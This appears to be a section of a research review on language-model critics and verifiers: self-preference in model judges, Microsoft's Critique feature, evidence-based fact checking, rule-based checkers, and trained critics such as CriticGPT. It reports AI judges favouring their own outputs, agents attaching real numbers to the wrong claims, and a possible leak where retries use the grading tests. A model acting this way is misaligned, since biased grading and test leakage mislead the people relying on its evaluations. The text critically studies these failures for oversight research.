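Language models that grade answers tend to favor their own over those of other models, a bias known as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it among the known biases of model judges, along with preferring an answer for its position or length. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own writing to some degree. According to the summary of their work in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), the better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own text.

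A fresh session would not remove this cause, because the text's style stays the same. It would remove the effect of being told, or seeing from the conversation, who wrote the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports tests of this effect in which models rated code and the harmfulness of short stories. The models rated their own earlier output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model.

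A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may deserve their high rank. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had each judge rank a set of answers to medical questions that included its own. Claude Opus placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so that figure alone isn't evidence of bias. The study therefore compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the rank that outside judges gave it. By this measure every judge favored itself, and the two GPT models, Terra and Sol, did so most.

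The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and rarely ranked their own first, yet each still ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The result can also depend on the measure. Terra appeared to be the harshest judge of its own work on numerical scores, but it still ranked its answers above 93.7% of the others. A judge may also rank its own answer higher because it repeats the mistake it made when writing it. Comparison with outside judges cannot distinguish this shared error from favoritism.

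Choosing another model from the same family may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines panels of model judges, cites evidence that judges favor models that are from their own family or behave like them.

It is less clear how much self-preference affects a critic asked to find faults. In Tanveer's experiment, the model that reviewed its own solutions rejected 35% of the correct ones. A prompt that asks for errors may bias a model towards rejection more than self-preference biases it towards approval.

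### Microsoft's Critique

In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model writes the report and Claude, which comes from a different company, then reviews it. Critique is the default for organisations that allow Anthropic's models, within a program for trying new features early. Another feature, Council, has both models write full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

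According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), on Microsoft's blog, Claude reviews the report by checking whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the request fully, and whether a precise citation supports each key claim. Claude then writes an improved version itself. This avoids the problem of a writer that ignores criticism, but no one checks the reviewer's changes.

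Microsoft tested the feature on *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity. It contains 100 research tasks adapted from users' requests, in ten fields including medicine, law and finance. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as dangerous medical advice. A language model grades each report against the criteria. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the report meets, as a percentage of the highest possible sum, with a minimum of zero.

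Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also reports this gain as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. Perplexity's system scored 70.5 in the DRACO paper, but the judge there was a Gemini model. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges that Zhong and colleagues tried. They found that the scores changed with the judge but the ranking of systems stayed the same.

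The 13.8% figure compares Researcher with Perplexity's product, which uses different models, search tools and instructions, so it does not show what the critic contributed. Some coverage presented the figure misleadingly. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft's claim that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher", and Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* credits the rise to Critique.

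Microsoft also tested Researcher without the critic. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than the single-model version on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher on presentation and 2.58 higher on factual accuracy. These gains were statistically significant, as were those in eight of the ten fields. The text of the announcement gives no total score for the single-model version.

The trade site Cloud Wars reports the gains in breadth and presentation as 32% and 46%, so the single-model scores were about 10 and 7. These are too low to be plausible as percentage scores for each category, which suggests they are each category's contribution to the total. If so, a rough estimate is that the critic added about 9 points, not counting any gain in citation quality, and that Researcher would have scored at most about 48 without it, slightly below Perplexity's system.

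This comparison is better evidence for the critic than the one with Perplexity, because both versions are the same product. Any bias GPT-5.2 has toward GPT's writing would have favored the version without Claude. But Microsoft published no result for a GPT model reviewing the draft with the same instructions, so the test does not show that the critic had to come from another company. In Microsoft's figures, factual accuracy improved the least of the three categories with published gains, even though it has the most criteria. According to Axios, Critique costs about 20% more than a single model and Council about 2.5 times as much.

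## Critics that check claims against evidence

Two models can share a mistaken belief, so a second model does not always catch the first one's error. Search results, database records, program output and source documents do not depend on what either model learned in training. They can expose an error that the writer repeats every time, and they can also supply the correct value, so the writer doesn't have to guess again. The critic can still fail to find the right evidence, misread it or match it to the wrong claim.

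### CRITIC: a search engine and a Python interpreter

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. One model acts as both writer and critic, guided by worked examples in its prompts. It drafts an answer, then writes search queries to test whether the answer is plausible and true. A program sends each query to Google, opens the top page and returns up to 400 characters of it. After at most seven exchanges with the search tool, the model writes a critique and revises its answer. The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

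Gou and colleagues also ran the same prompts without the search to measure what it contributed, so the model had to write the "evidence" from memory. They used 500 questions from each of three public sets. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched an accepted answer.

| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer, no review | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
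| Review without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Review with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Most common of ten answers, no review | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| Review with search, wrong answers only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

Search produced most of the gain on AmbigNQ and nearly all of it on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, a vote among ten independent answers did as well as review with search, although the two methods were not matched for computing. The method in the last row relies on the answer key, a flaw that Huang and colleagues had criticised in other studies. It scored 4 to 8 points higher than ordinary review with search, which suggests that the critic changed a fair number of right answers to wrong ones even with a search engine.

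For mathematics, the model wrote a program and the critic saw the Python interpreter's error messages and results. ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.5% to 78.2%, but it also reached 77.0% when the critic saw no program output. The interpreter's output can show that a program crashed or returned an implausible number, but not that the program solves the wrong problem. Llama 2's calculation about the duck eggs had the same kind of error.

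### From claim to verdict

A long answer contains many claims, and a single verdict on the whole text says little about any of them. Later systems therefore check claims separately. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes a typical loop for a system that writes long documents from a private collection of sources:

1. A filter drops sentences that only connect or decorate. A small language model splits the rest into single facts and replaces pronouns with names, so that each fact makes sense alone.
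2. The program retrieves the five passages in the collection that are closest in meaning to the claim.
3. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another labels the claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted.
4. If too many claims fail, the program turns them into new search queries and fetches more evidence. A revising model then corrects only the sentences at fault.
5. The new text goes back to step 1, for at most three rounds.

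Step 1 would split ChatGPT's false account of Kalai's dissertation into three claims, one about the title, one about the university and one about the year.

*DeepFact* (2026) compares several systems that came after CRITIC. FactCheck-GPT splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each and issues corrections. SAFE runs a series of Google searches for each fact, and VeriScore skips unverifiable claims. FIRE lets the model either give a verdict or search again at each step.

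Newer systems try to search less or choose better sources. In *EAVer* (2026), the model marks its confidence in each claim, groups the claims by subject, and searches only for groups that contain a doubtful claim. This saves searches, but errors the model is confident about may never be checked against evidence. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) chooses its tool by the type of claim: web search for general facts, scholarly databases for research, and a program for calculations. In *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the critic names the type of error, and a planning model uses that label to decide whether to retrieve more documents, rephrase the question or write the answer again.

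*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine models with document search, reports that a separate checking stage roughly doubles the time a user waits. It also describes a failure in which the model attaches irrelevant evidence to a claim because the format requires a citation.

### Chemical formulas and formation energies

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* tested whether a critic can correct facts that the writer never learned, by giving 528 prompts about compounds and crystals to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The critic was an ordinary program that extracted claims, such as a molecular formula, and ran the check that used the fewest resources and could still decide each one. Checks of the notation settled 41% of the claims, lookups in databases such as PubChem settled 49%, and tables of measured or calculated properties settled the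 other 10%. When a check failed, the program gave the model the reference value and asked it to answer again.

When the models committed to a molecular formula, their error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Almost all of the improvement came from the two open models, with Qwen falling from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek from 20% to 2%. GPT-5.5 made almost no errors to begin with, and Claude's change from 10% to 8% was not significant. Errors were concentrated among obscure compounds, with error rates ranging from 0% for the best-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. The program looked up a reference value less than a third as often as a system that supplies evidence with every prompt.

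The study's equation for the error rate is equivalent to the net-effect formula. The program caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models repaired 97% of those. This predicts a remaining error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, ignoring any right answers that became wrong.

Repair succeeded 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of claim, but detection rates varied much more. For formation energies (the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements), the program caught only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

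The researchers then added a second detector, which took eight samples from the model and flagged an answer when the samples disagreed. Recall rose from 19% to about 95% wherever the program could extract a value, but the error rate stayed the same or rose slightly. One reason is that formation energies vary between samples whether or not the original answer is right. The detector flagged 94% of Claude's answers, including 94% of the correct ones, and only 28% of its flags were on wrong answers.

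The other reason is that disagreement between samples does not reveal the correct value. The model had to guess again, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the new attempt. If that figure includes answers that were already right, as most of Claude's flagged answers were, it isn't directly comparable with the 80% to 97% for repairs. The paper draws no causal conclusion about accuracy from this second stage and lists the question as open among its limitations.

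When the models criticised their own answers without outside information, the error rate for formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, because they spoiled 55 right answers and corrected only 35 wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification did no better. Drawing eight answers and choosing among them cut the error rate to 21%, slightly better than the database critic, but took about eight times the compute of a single answer, compared with 1.75 times for the database critic. Extra attempts can help when a model has seen a value but recalls it unreliably, since one of the eight may be right, but they do not help with a formula the model never learned.

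The database critic had three further weaknesses:

- **Formatting.** Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, yet the critic left its error rate unchanged. The model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the extraction program could not read.
- **Mismatched standards.** The program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct. The models had given experimental values, and the database held calculated ones, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower.
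- **Scope.** In 52 tasks where the answer depended on a formula or an energy, correcting those facts did not improve the final answers (83% before, 80% after). The program did not check the arithmetic that followed. Once it did, accuracy reached 90%, with the improvement concentrated in Qwen.

### Real quotations for the wrong claim

A claim can be compared directly with a database value, but checking it against a passage of text is harder because someone has to judge what the passage supports. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 578 clinical notes from a public health system in Dallas. The task was to decide which of seven findings each note recorded: six symptoms that can indicate colorectal cancer in younger adults, and a family history of the disease. A clinician labelled 4,033 pairs of note and finding.

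The system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to answer yes or no for each finding and quote its evidence. It then checked the answers in layers:

- **Grounding.** A program compares the quotation with the note, first looking for an exact match and then measuring how closely the wording overlaps.
- **Clinical validity.** A language model reads the whole note and judges whether the passage affirms the finding, concerns this patient at this time, and is about the finding in question.
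- **Negative answers.** The system searches the note for signs that a finding marked "no" was present after all.

In one case, the model reported abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation was accurate, so it would pass the grounding check, as well as any citation check that only confirms that the source exists and contains the quoted words. But the passage describes rectal bleeding, and only the validity check detected the mismatch.

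The checks flagged 367 claims, some of them for more than one reason:

| Fault | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Clinical validity | 222 |
| "No" despite evidence in the note | 189 |
| Quotation only weakly matched the note | 46 |
| No evidence cited | 13 |
| Quotation not found in the note | 8 |

Hooman and colleagues conclude that the most common error was citing genuine text for the wrong claim. The counts support this less strongly than they seem to. The 222 and the 189 add up to 44 more than 367, so at least 44 of the validity failures were negative answers. Validity failures also include other faults, such as a symptom that the patient once had or that a relative has. The counts are also the system's own diagnoses, which no clinician confirmed. In 226 of the 367 cases, the system ended with the label it had started with, so some of the flags were probably false.

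The pipeline raised the share of positive findings that were right from 76.4% to 84.9%, while the share of real findings it detected barely changed (70.5% to 70.2%). Across the seven findings, it corrected 98 labels and introduced 35 errors. One clinician supplied all the reference labels, and the data came from a single institution.

Other studies also found real sources attached to the wrong claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Of 53 numbers without support, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The share was 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 biomedical citations whose identifiers led to real records. One model rated 16% of the cited papers as not supporting the claim at all, and another rated 11% that way.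 The first model rated only 37% as fully supporting the claim.

A working link is weak evidence that a claim is correct. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the share of claims that passed a fact check ranged from 24% to 77%. Human experts also cite sources that don't support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) used a model to screen citations in clinical guidelines written by experts, and two annotators then examined 100 of the cases. In 32 of them, the cited article contradicted the statement, though *Med-V1* notes that such a statement is not necessarily false.

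Models can catch some of these mistakes when they have the source. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a test in which six systems received papers and sometimes claimed that a paper closely matched a new research question. Independent checks found 26 of 38 such claims wrong. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, and the share of wrong claims has a margin of error from 38% to 100%.

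### A calculator for financial reports

In two studies of question answering over financial reports, the writer and the critic both had the source document. Fatemi and Hu (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering with a Multi-Agent Reflection Framework*, reported that a critic improved answers to numerical questions about tables and text. Tan, Seng and colleagues (2025), in *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, point out that the critic in that study reviewed only answers already known to be wrong. The 2024 gains, 5.2% on one set of questions and 3.8% on the other, therefore don't account for any right answers the critic might have made wrong.

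Tan, Seng and colleagues at American Express instead ran the critic on every question, without revealing the correct answers. They used 717 questions from one public set and 883 from another, and two models, described only as a 70-billion-parameter open model and a stronger closed one. They also tested a more cautious critic, which could keep its answer if it was very confident, and a calculator. With the calculator, the model lists the equations in its answer, Python evaluates them, and the model receives the results. The table averages accuracy over the two sets.

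| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| With critic | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| With cautious critic | 69.1% | 79.3% |
| With calculator | 77.7% | 82.6% |
| With critic and calculator | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| With cautious critic and calculator | 75.8% | 82.7% |

The ordinary critic slightly lowered accuracy for both models, because it led the writer to change about as many correct answers to wrong ones as the reverse. For example, one question asked how much "other assets" had changed between two years. The writer first subtracted the two figures in that row and got the correct $8,590 (in thousands). After the critic objected that the question meant *total* other assets, the writer changed its answer to $29,215.

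The calculator raised the weaker model's accuracy by 9.4 points and the stronger model's by 3.4. On the first set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 79.7% when the answer was a decimal, but only from 86.9% to 87.9% when it was a whole number. The calculator corrects arithmetic but would not detect a figure taken from the wrong row. Adding the ordinary critic to the calculator lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Some of that drop could come from the first prompt, which was worded slightly differently in the combined pipeline.

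### Fixed rules in place of model critics

The calculator and the database critic suggest a wider argument for using language models only on questions that require interpretation. Some checks have exact answers, such as whether an identifier leads to a record, whether a quoted sentence appears in a document, or whether a sum is right. A program gives the same result each time it runs one of these checks, and a developer can trace a mistake to a particular rule. A language model may misread the source or answer differently on the next run.

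*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared the two approaches on bibliographic references. The benchmark has 2,526 entries. About 40% are real, and the rest have faults such as an invented title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. The results below come from one part of the benchmark, which has 1,119 entries.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
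| Lookup of the publication's identifier (DOI) only | 22% | 4% |
| Rule-based program | 82% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

With database access, GPT-5.1 caught more faults but also flagged nearly half of the real references. It tended to treat a single failed lookup as proof that a reference was invented, although real references can be missing from a database. The rule-based program avoided this error but reached no decision on 14% of the entries, which count as accepted in the table. It caught 99% of the faults among the entries it did decide. Passing only the undecided entries to a language model gave the best result.

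Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results and those of the combination as an upper limit. Even a false alarm rate of 4% creates a lot of extra checking when faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 references were faulty, the combination would flag 99 of them along with about 366 correct ones, which a person would have to sort out. The benchmark also tests only whether a reference is accurate, not whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for.

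The main weakness of rules is limited coverage. In the clinical study, an older system based on vocabulary lists and rules for negation was about as precise as the four-stage pipeline (84.6% against 84.9%), but found 61% of the real findings, compared with the pipeline's 70%. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (2026) notes that rules for verifying identifiers and dates also leave most free text unchecked. Rules can fail on short answers too. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a grader that applies fixed rules first and calls a language model when they cannot decide, usually because the answer is a paraphrase, uses another name for the same thing or is formatted differently.

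Developers can widen the coverage by having a model write the rules. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a method that generates small Python checks from labelled examples and searches for the combination that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Giving these checks to a model as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 points.

Someone still has to decide which claims the rules can settle, and models seem to do this badly. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested them on 73 criteria from an AI agent that handles credit. The models tended to claim that a fixed check could settle criteria that required judgement. Only 24 of the criteria required judgement, so the size of the error is very uncertain, but every model erred in the same direction. The researchers recommend that people decide in advance which criteria a fixed check can settle.

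### Claims that no document settles

Any evidence check depends on finding the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared checking with ordinary search to checking with the right evidence supplied from the start.

| Accuracy of the verdicts | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Further search when unsure | 47.6% | 56.4% |
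| Correct evidence supplied | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The drop on ClimateCheck after further searching was only two claims. Supplying the right evidence made a much larger difference, especially on AVeriTeC, so most errors there came from retrieval. On ClimateCheck, 29% of verdicts were wrong even with the right evidence supplied, and better search could not correct those.

When a search finds nothing, the claim may be false, or it may be true but poorly documented. A checker with only two labels has to treat both cases alike. *EAVer*, for example, labels a claim "unsupported" whenever the evidence does not confirm it, and a pipeline that deletes such claims will remove true statements about obscure subjects. The checker in *OpenFC* (2026) can label a claim supported, refuted, unresolved or conflicting, and must search for evidence on both sides before it decides. An unresolved claim can then lead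 to an abstention or a warning rather than another guess.

A retrieved page can be wrong. CRITIC read only the first Google result and did not separately check whether it was accurate. *OpenFC* instructs its model to prefer credible and clearly dated sources, but the model still has to judge which sources are credible. Even an authoritative database can mislead, as the band-gap values did, if its figures apply to a slightly different question.

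Some claims can't be settled by any document. When *DeepFact* compared checkers with reference labels, part of the disagreement came from claims that were subjective, ambiguous or too vague to verify. For example, whether a treatment is "promising" depends on the standard used. Records can also contradict themselves, as when some of the clinical notes mentioned a symptom early in a visit and later described it as resolved. In 59 cases, the system was still switching between yes and no after five rounds of checking, and it passed these to a person.

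## Training models to criticise

A new program or a long argument often has no record to compare it with, so a critic has to find the faults by reading. Models do this poorly when they are only prompted to, and the studies of prompted self-critique traced most failures to the feedback. Developers can try to improve that feedback by training models to criticise.

### Critics that help human reviewers

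The first models trained as critics were meant to help people evaluate answers. Developers use human ratings to adjust a model after pretraining, but raters miss faults in long or technical answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written examples of three tasks: summarising one aspect of a text, criticising such a summary, and improving it in response. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism pointed out that the setting was a video game.

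The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight suggestions from the model. People with suggestions listed about 50% more faults. Some of the extra faults could have been bad suggestions that people accepted too easily, so the researchers also used summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults reported with help to be valid, and 73% of those reported without it, so the suggestions did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticism.

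However, Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at judging whether an answer contained a flaw than at stating the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. They also found that revising an answer after criticism worked about as well as writing eight fresh answers and keeping the one the model rated best, which used roughly the same compute.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that criticises programs. They replaced imitation with human ratings of the criticism:

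1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote, describes it, and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered program.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

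A rater who knows which bug was planted can tell whether a critique found it. Without planted bugs, raters agreed with one another less, and the resulting critics did much worse.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they were not specialists and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

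CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and much more often than people did. The longer its list of faults, the more likely the list was to contain both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of:

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

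In an invented example, one critique covers two passages and scores 1.0, and another covers five and scores 0.4. The program adds λ to the score for each passage and picks the critique with the higher total. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so it picks the short critique. With λ at 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would require a separate training run for each. The earlier formula for a critic's net effect suggests that longer critiques are better suited to writers that are wrong more often.

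Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the ratings of such answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

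### Rewarding the verdict or the improvement

Human ratings are expensive, so newer methods often reward the critic automatically, using questions with known answers. The developer can reward the critic for judging the draft correctly, or reward it when the writer's revised answer is right. These rewards train the critic differently. If the critic rejects a wrong draft but gives poor advice, and the writer replaces one wrong answer with another, only the first method rewards the critic. If the critic rejects a correct draft and the writer ignores it, only the second method rewards the critic, even though its verdict was wrong.

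In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried rewarding only the outcome of the revision. They trained a critic on mathematics questions while keeping the writer fixed, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for both roles. When the critic earned a point for every right revised answer, it became too cautious. The writer changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. A second scheme gave 1 point for a correction and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. The critic then became too eager, and the writer corrected more wrong answers but spoiled no fewer right ones. Under both schemes, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

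The solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict matches the answer key and nothing otherwise, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, it earns 1 point if the revised answer is right and 0.2 if its verdict is correct. Both stages also penalise the critic for moving too far from its earlier version, which keeps it from losing what it has already learned.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter writer's accuracy after revision, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets. MATH consists of competition problems, GSM8K of school mathematics problems and AQuA of multiple-choice algebra problems. The critic in the third row comes from CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the outcome of the revision.

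| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Critic trained on examples only | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.5% (68.7%) |
| Critic rewarded for the revision | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
| Two-stage critic | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

The two-stage critic raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, but by only 2.4 points on AQuA, or six questions out of 254. The clearest improvement was in its verdicts. On GSM8K, a critic that approved every draft would be correct 75.7% of the time. The critic trained on examples was barely better, at 79.4%, but the two-stage critic was much better, at 90.4%.

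The order of the stages matters less than one would expect from the paper's account of the failed rewards. On MATH, the smaller model reached 48.6% with both stages, 47.6% with only the second and 45.9% with only the first. Removing the first stage probably made little difference because the second also rewards correct verdicts.

Xi and colleagues also made an equal-compute comparison, which most studies of self-critique lack. One round of drafting, criticism and revision takes three calls, so they compared a vote over a number of rounds with a vote over three times as many independent answers, and the rounds with the critic did better. Their main comparisons omit another relevant baseline, a writer that receives the same reinforcement learning in place of the critic.

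### Rewards for texts without an answer key

An essay has no answer key, and rewarding a critic for the improved text may credit it with changes the writer would have made anyway. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this by giving Qwen3-8B different kinds of feedback on the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.3 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a language model grades.

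| Feedback before the revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for improved revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole process | 2.78 |

In the last row, a judge read the draft, critique and revision together and checked whether the critique had named a real weakness, whether the writer had followed it, and whether that aspect of the text had improved. About a third of the best gain would have occurred without a critique, so studies that lack a no-critique control probably overstate what their critics contribute.

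The gains are small, and models supplied both the rewards and the scores. In a blind test on 50 writing tasks, three students compared two versions of the writer model after further training on revisions. They preferred the version trained with the new critic in 35 cases and the version trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques in 7. This supports the method, although the test measured the effect of further training on the writer model, not the effect of a single round of criticism.

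### Learning from test results

A computer can check programs automatically by running them against tests. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a code writer and a critic together on the results of such tests. For each problem, the writer produces eight programs, and the critic comments on each one and estimates its chance of passing. Training rewards the critic for predicting the test result, for scoring passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and for naming the type of failure, such as a timeout or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

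The critic also influences how the writer learns. A pass or a fail says nothing about which of two failing programs was nearer to working, so Cao and He add the critic's opinion to the test result:

training signal = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is the program's test result relative to the other programs in the group, and S is the critic's estimate relative to its estimates for the others. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's estimates and the test results in that group. It is close to 1 when the critic ranks the programs correctly, and when it is 0 the critic's estimates have no effect. If all eight programs fail, ρ is undefined because the test results give no order to compare, so the formula doesn't help on the problems where help would be most useful.

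Qwen3-8B trained with the method solved 48.3% of problems on average across six sets, compared with 44.9% when trained on test results without a critic. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, it solved 18.3%, compared with 14.6% without a critic. Removing the critic's influence on the writer's training lowered the six-set average to 45.2%, and trusting the critic equally in every group lowered it to 46.0%. The trained critic had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.213 for a prompted critic.

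The headline result reflects both better training and the procedure the system uses to answer questions. The system writes eight programs, runs the three that the critic ranks highest, and tries again with the critic's comments if all three fail, for up to three rounds. With one round, the average was 46.9%. Cao and He define a passing program as one that passes the hidden tests, and they describe no separate tests for this stage. If the same tests guide the retries and grade the answer, part of the gain comes from the system finding out whether its programs pass the grading tests.

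The reliability figures are also inconsistent. The critic separates passing from failing programs with an AUROC of 0.728, but its reported rank correlation with the test results is 0.71. If few estimates are tied, the correlation can be at most about 0.4 at that AUROC, so the two figures probably come from different data.

### A small critic for large coding agents

A trained critic can be much smaller than the model it criticises. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the agent's work so far, checks it for 12 kinds of error, and gives general advice without commands or code. After 100 of the 150 permitted steps, the agent also receives a reminder to submit its work soon.

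The critics first learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, 29% of the 4-billion-parameter critic's advice was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's. Another 53% of the small critic's advice pointed in the right direction but was too vague. The researchers therefore had this critic write ten critiques at each point, asked a judge model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the critic to prefer the best.

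Only 43.4% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic's replies followed the required format, and 19.3% contained invented commands. After the first stage of training, these figures were 85.8% and 0%. Of the untrained critic's 354 error reports, 330 were about the agent not testing its work. The trained critic gave more varied advice. In one task, an agent kept adding copies of a function because it was using an unsuitable editing command, and the critic's advice was to rewrite the file another way.

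The table shows the share of 500 real software issues that each agent solved, and the share of runs in which it submitted its work.

| Coding agent | Solved, no critic | Solved, untrained 4B critic | Solved, trained 4B critic | Submitted, no critic | Submitted, trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
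| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Every agent did better with the trained critic, but GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B also submitted far more often. Some of their gains may come from the reminder alone, which no experiment tested without the critic. The comparison with the untrained critic is more informative: GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always submitted anyway, did worse with the untrained critic, while the trained one raised its success rate by 14.4 points. The reported figures are slightly inflated because they use the better of the two critique frequencies for each combination.

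Claude itself was a much stronger critic. Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the issues with general advice from Claude, and 40.6% when the prompt allowed Claude to give detailed advice, including code. Gandhi and colleagues found that the agent often copied that code. In 23 of the 50 tasks they examined, more than 30% of the lines in the submitted code came directly from the critic, compared with 1 of 50 under the general prompt.

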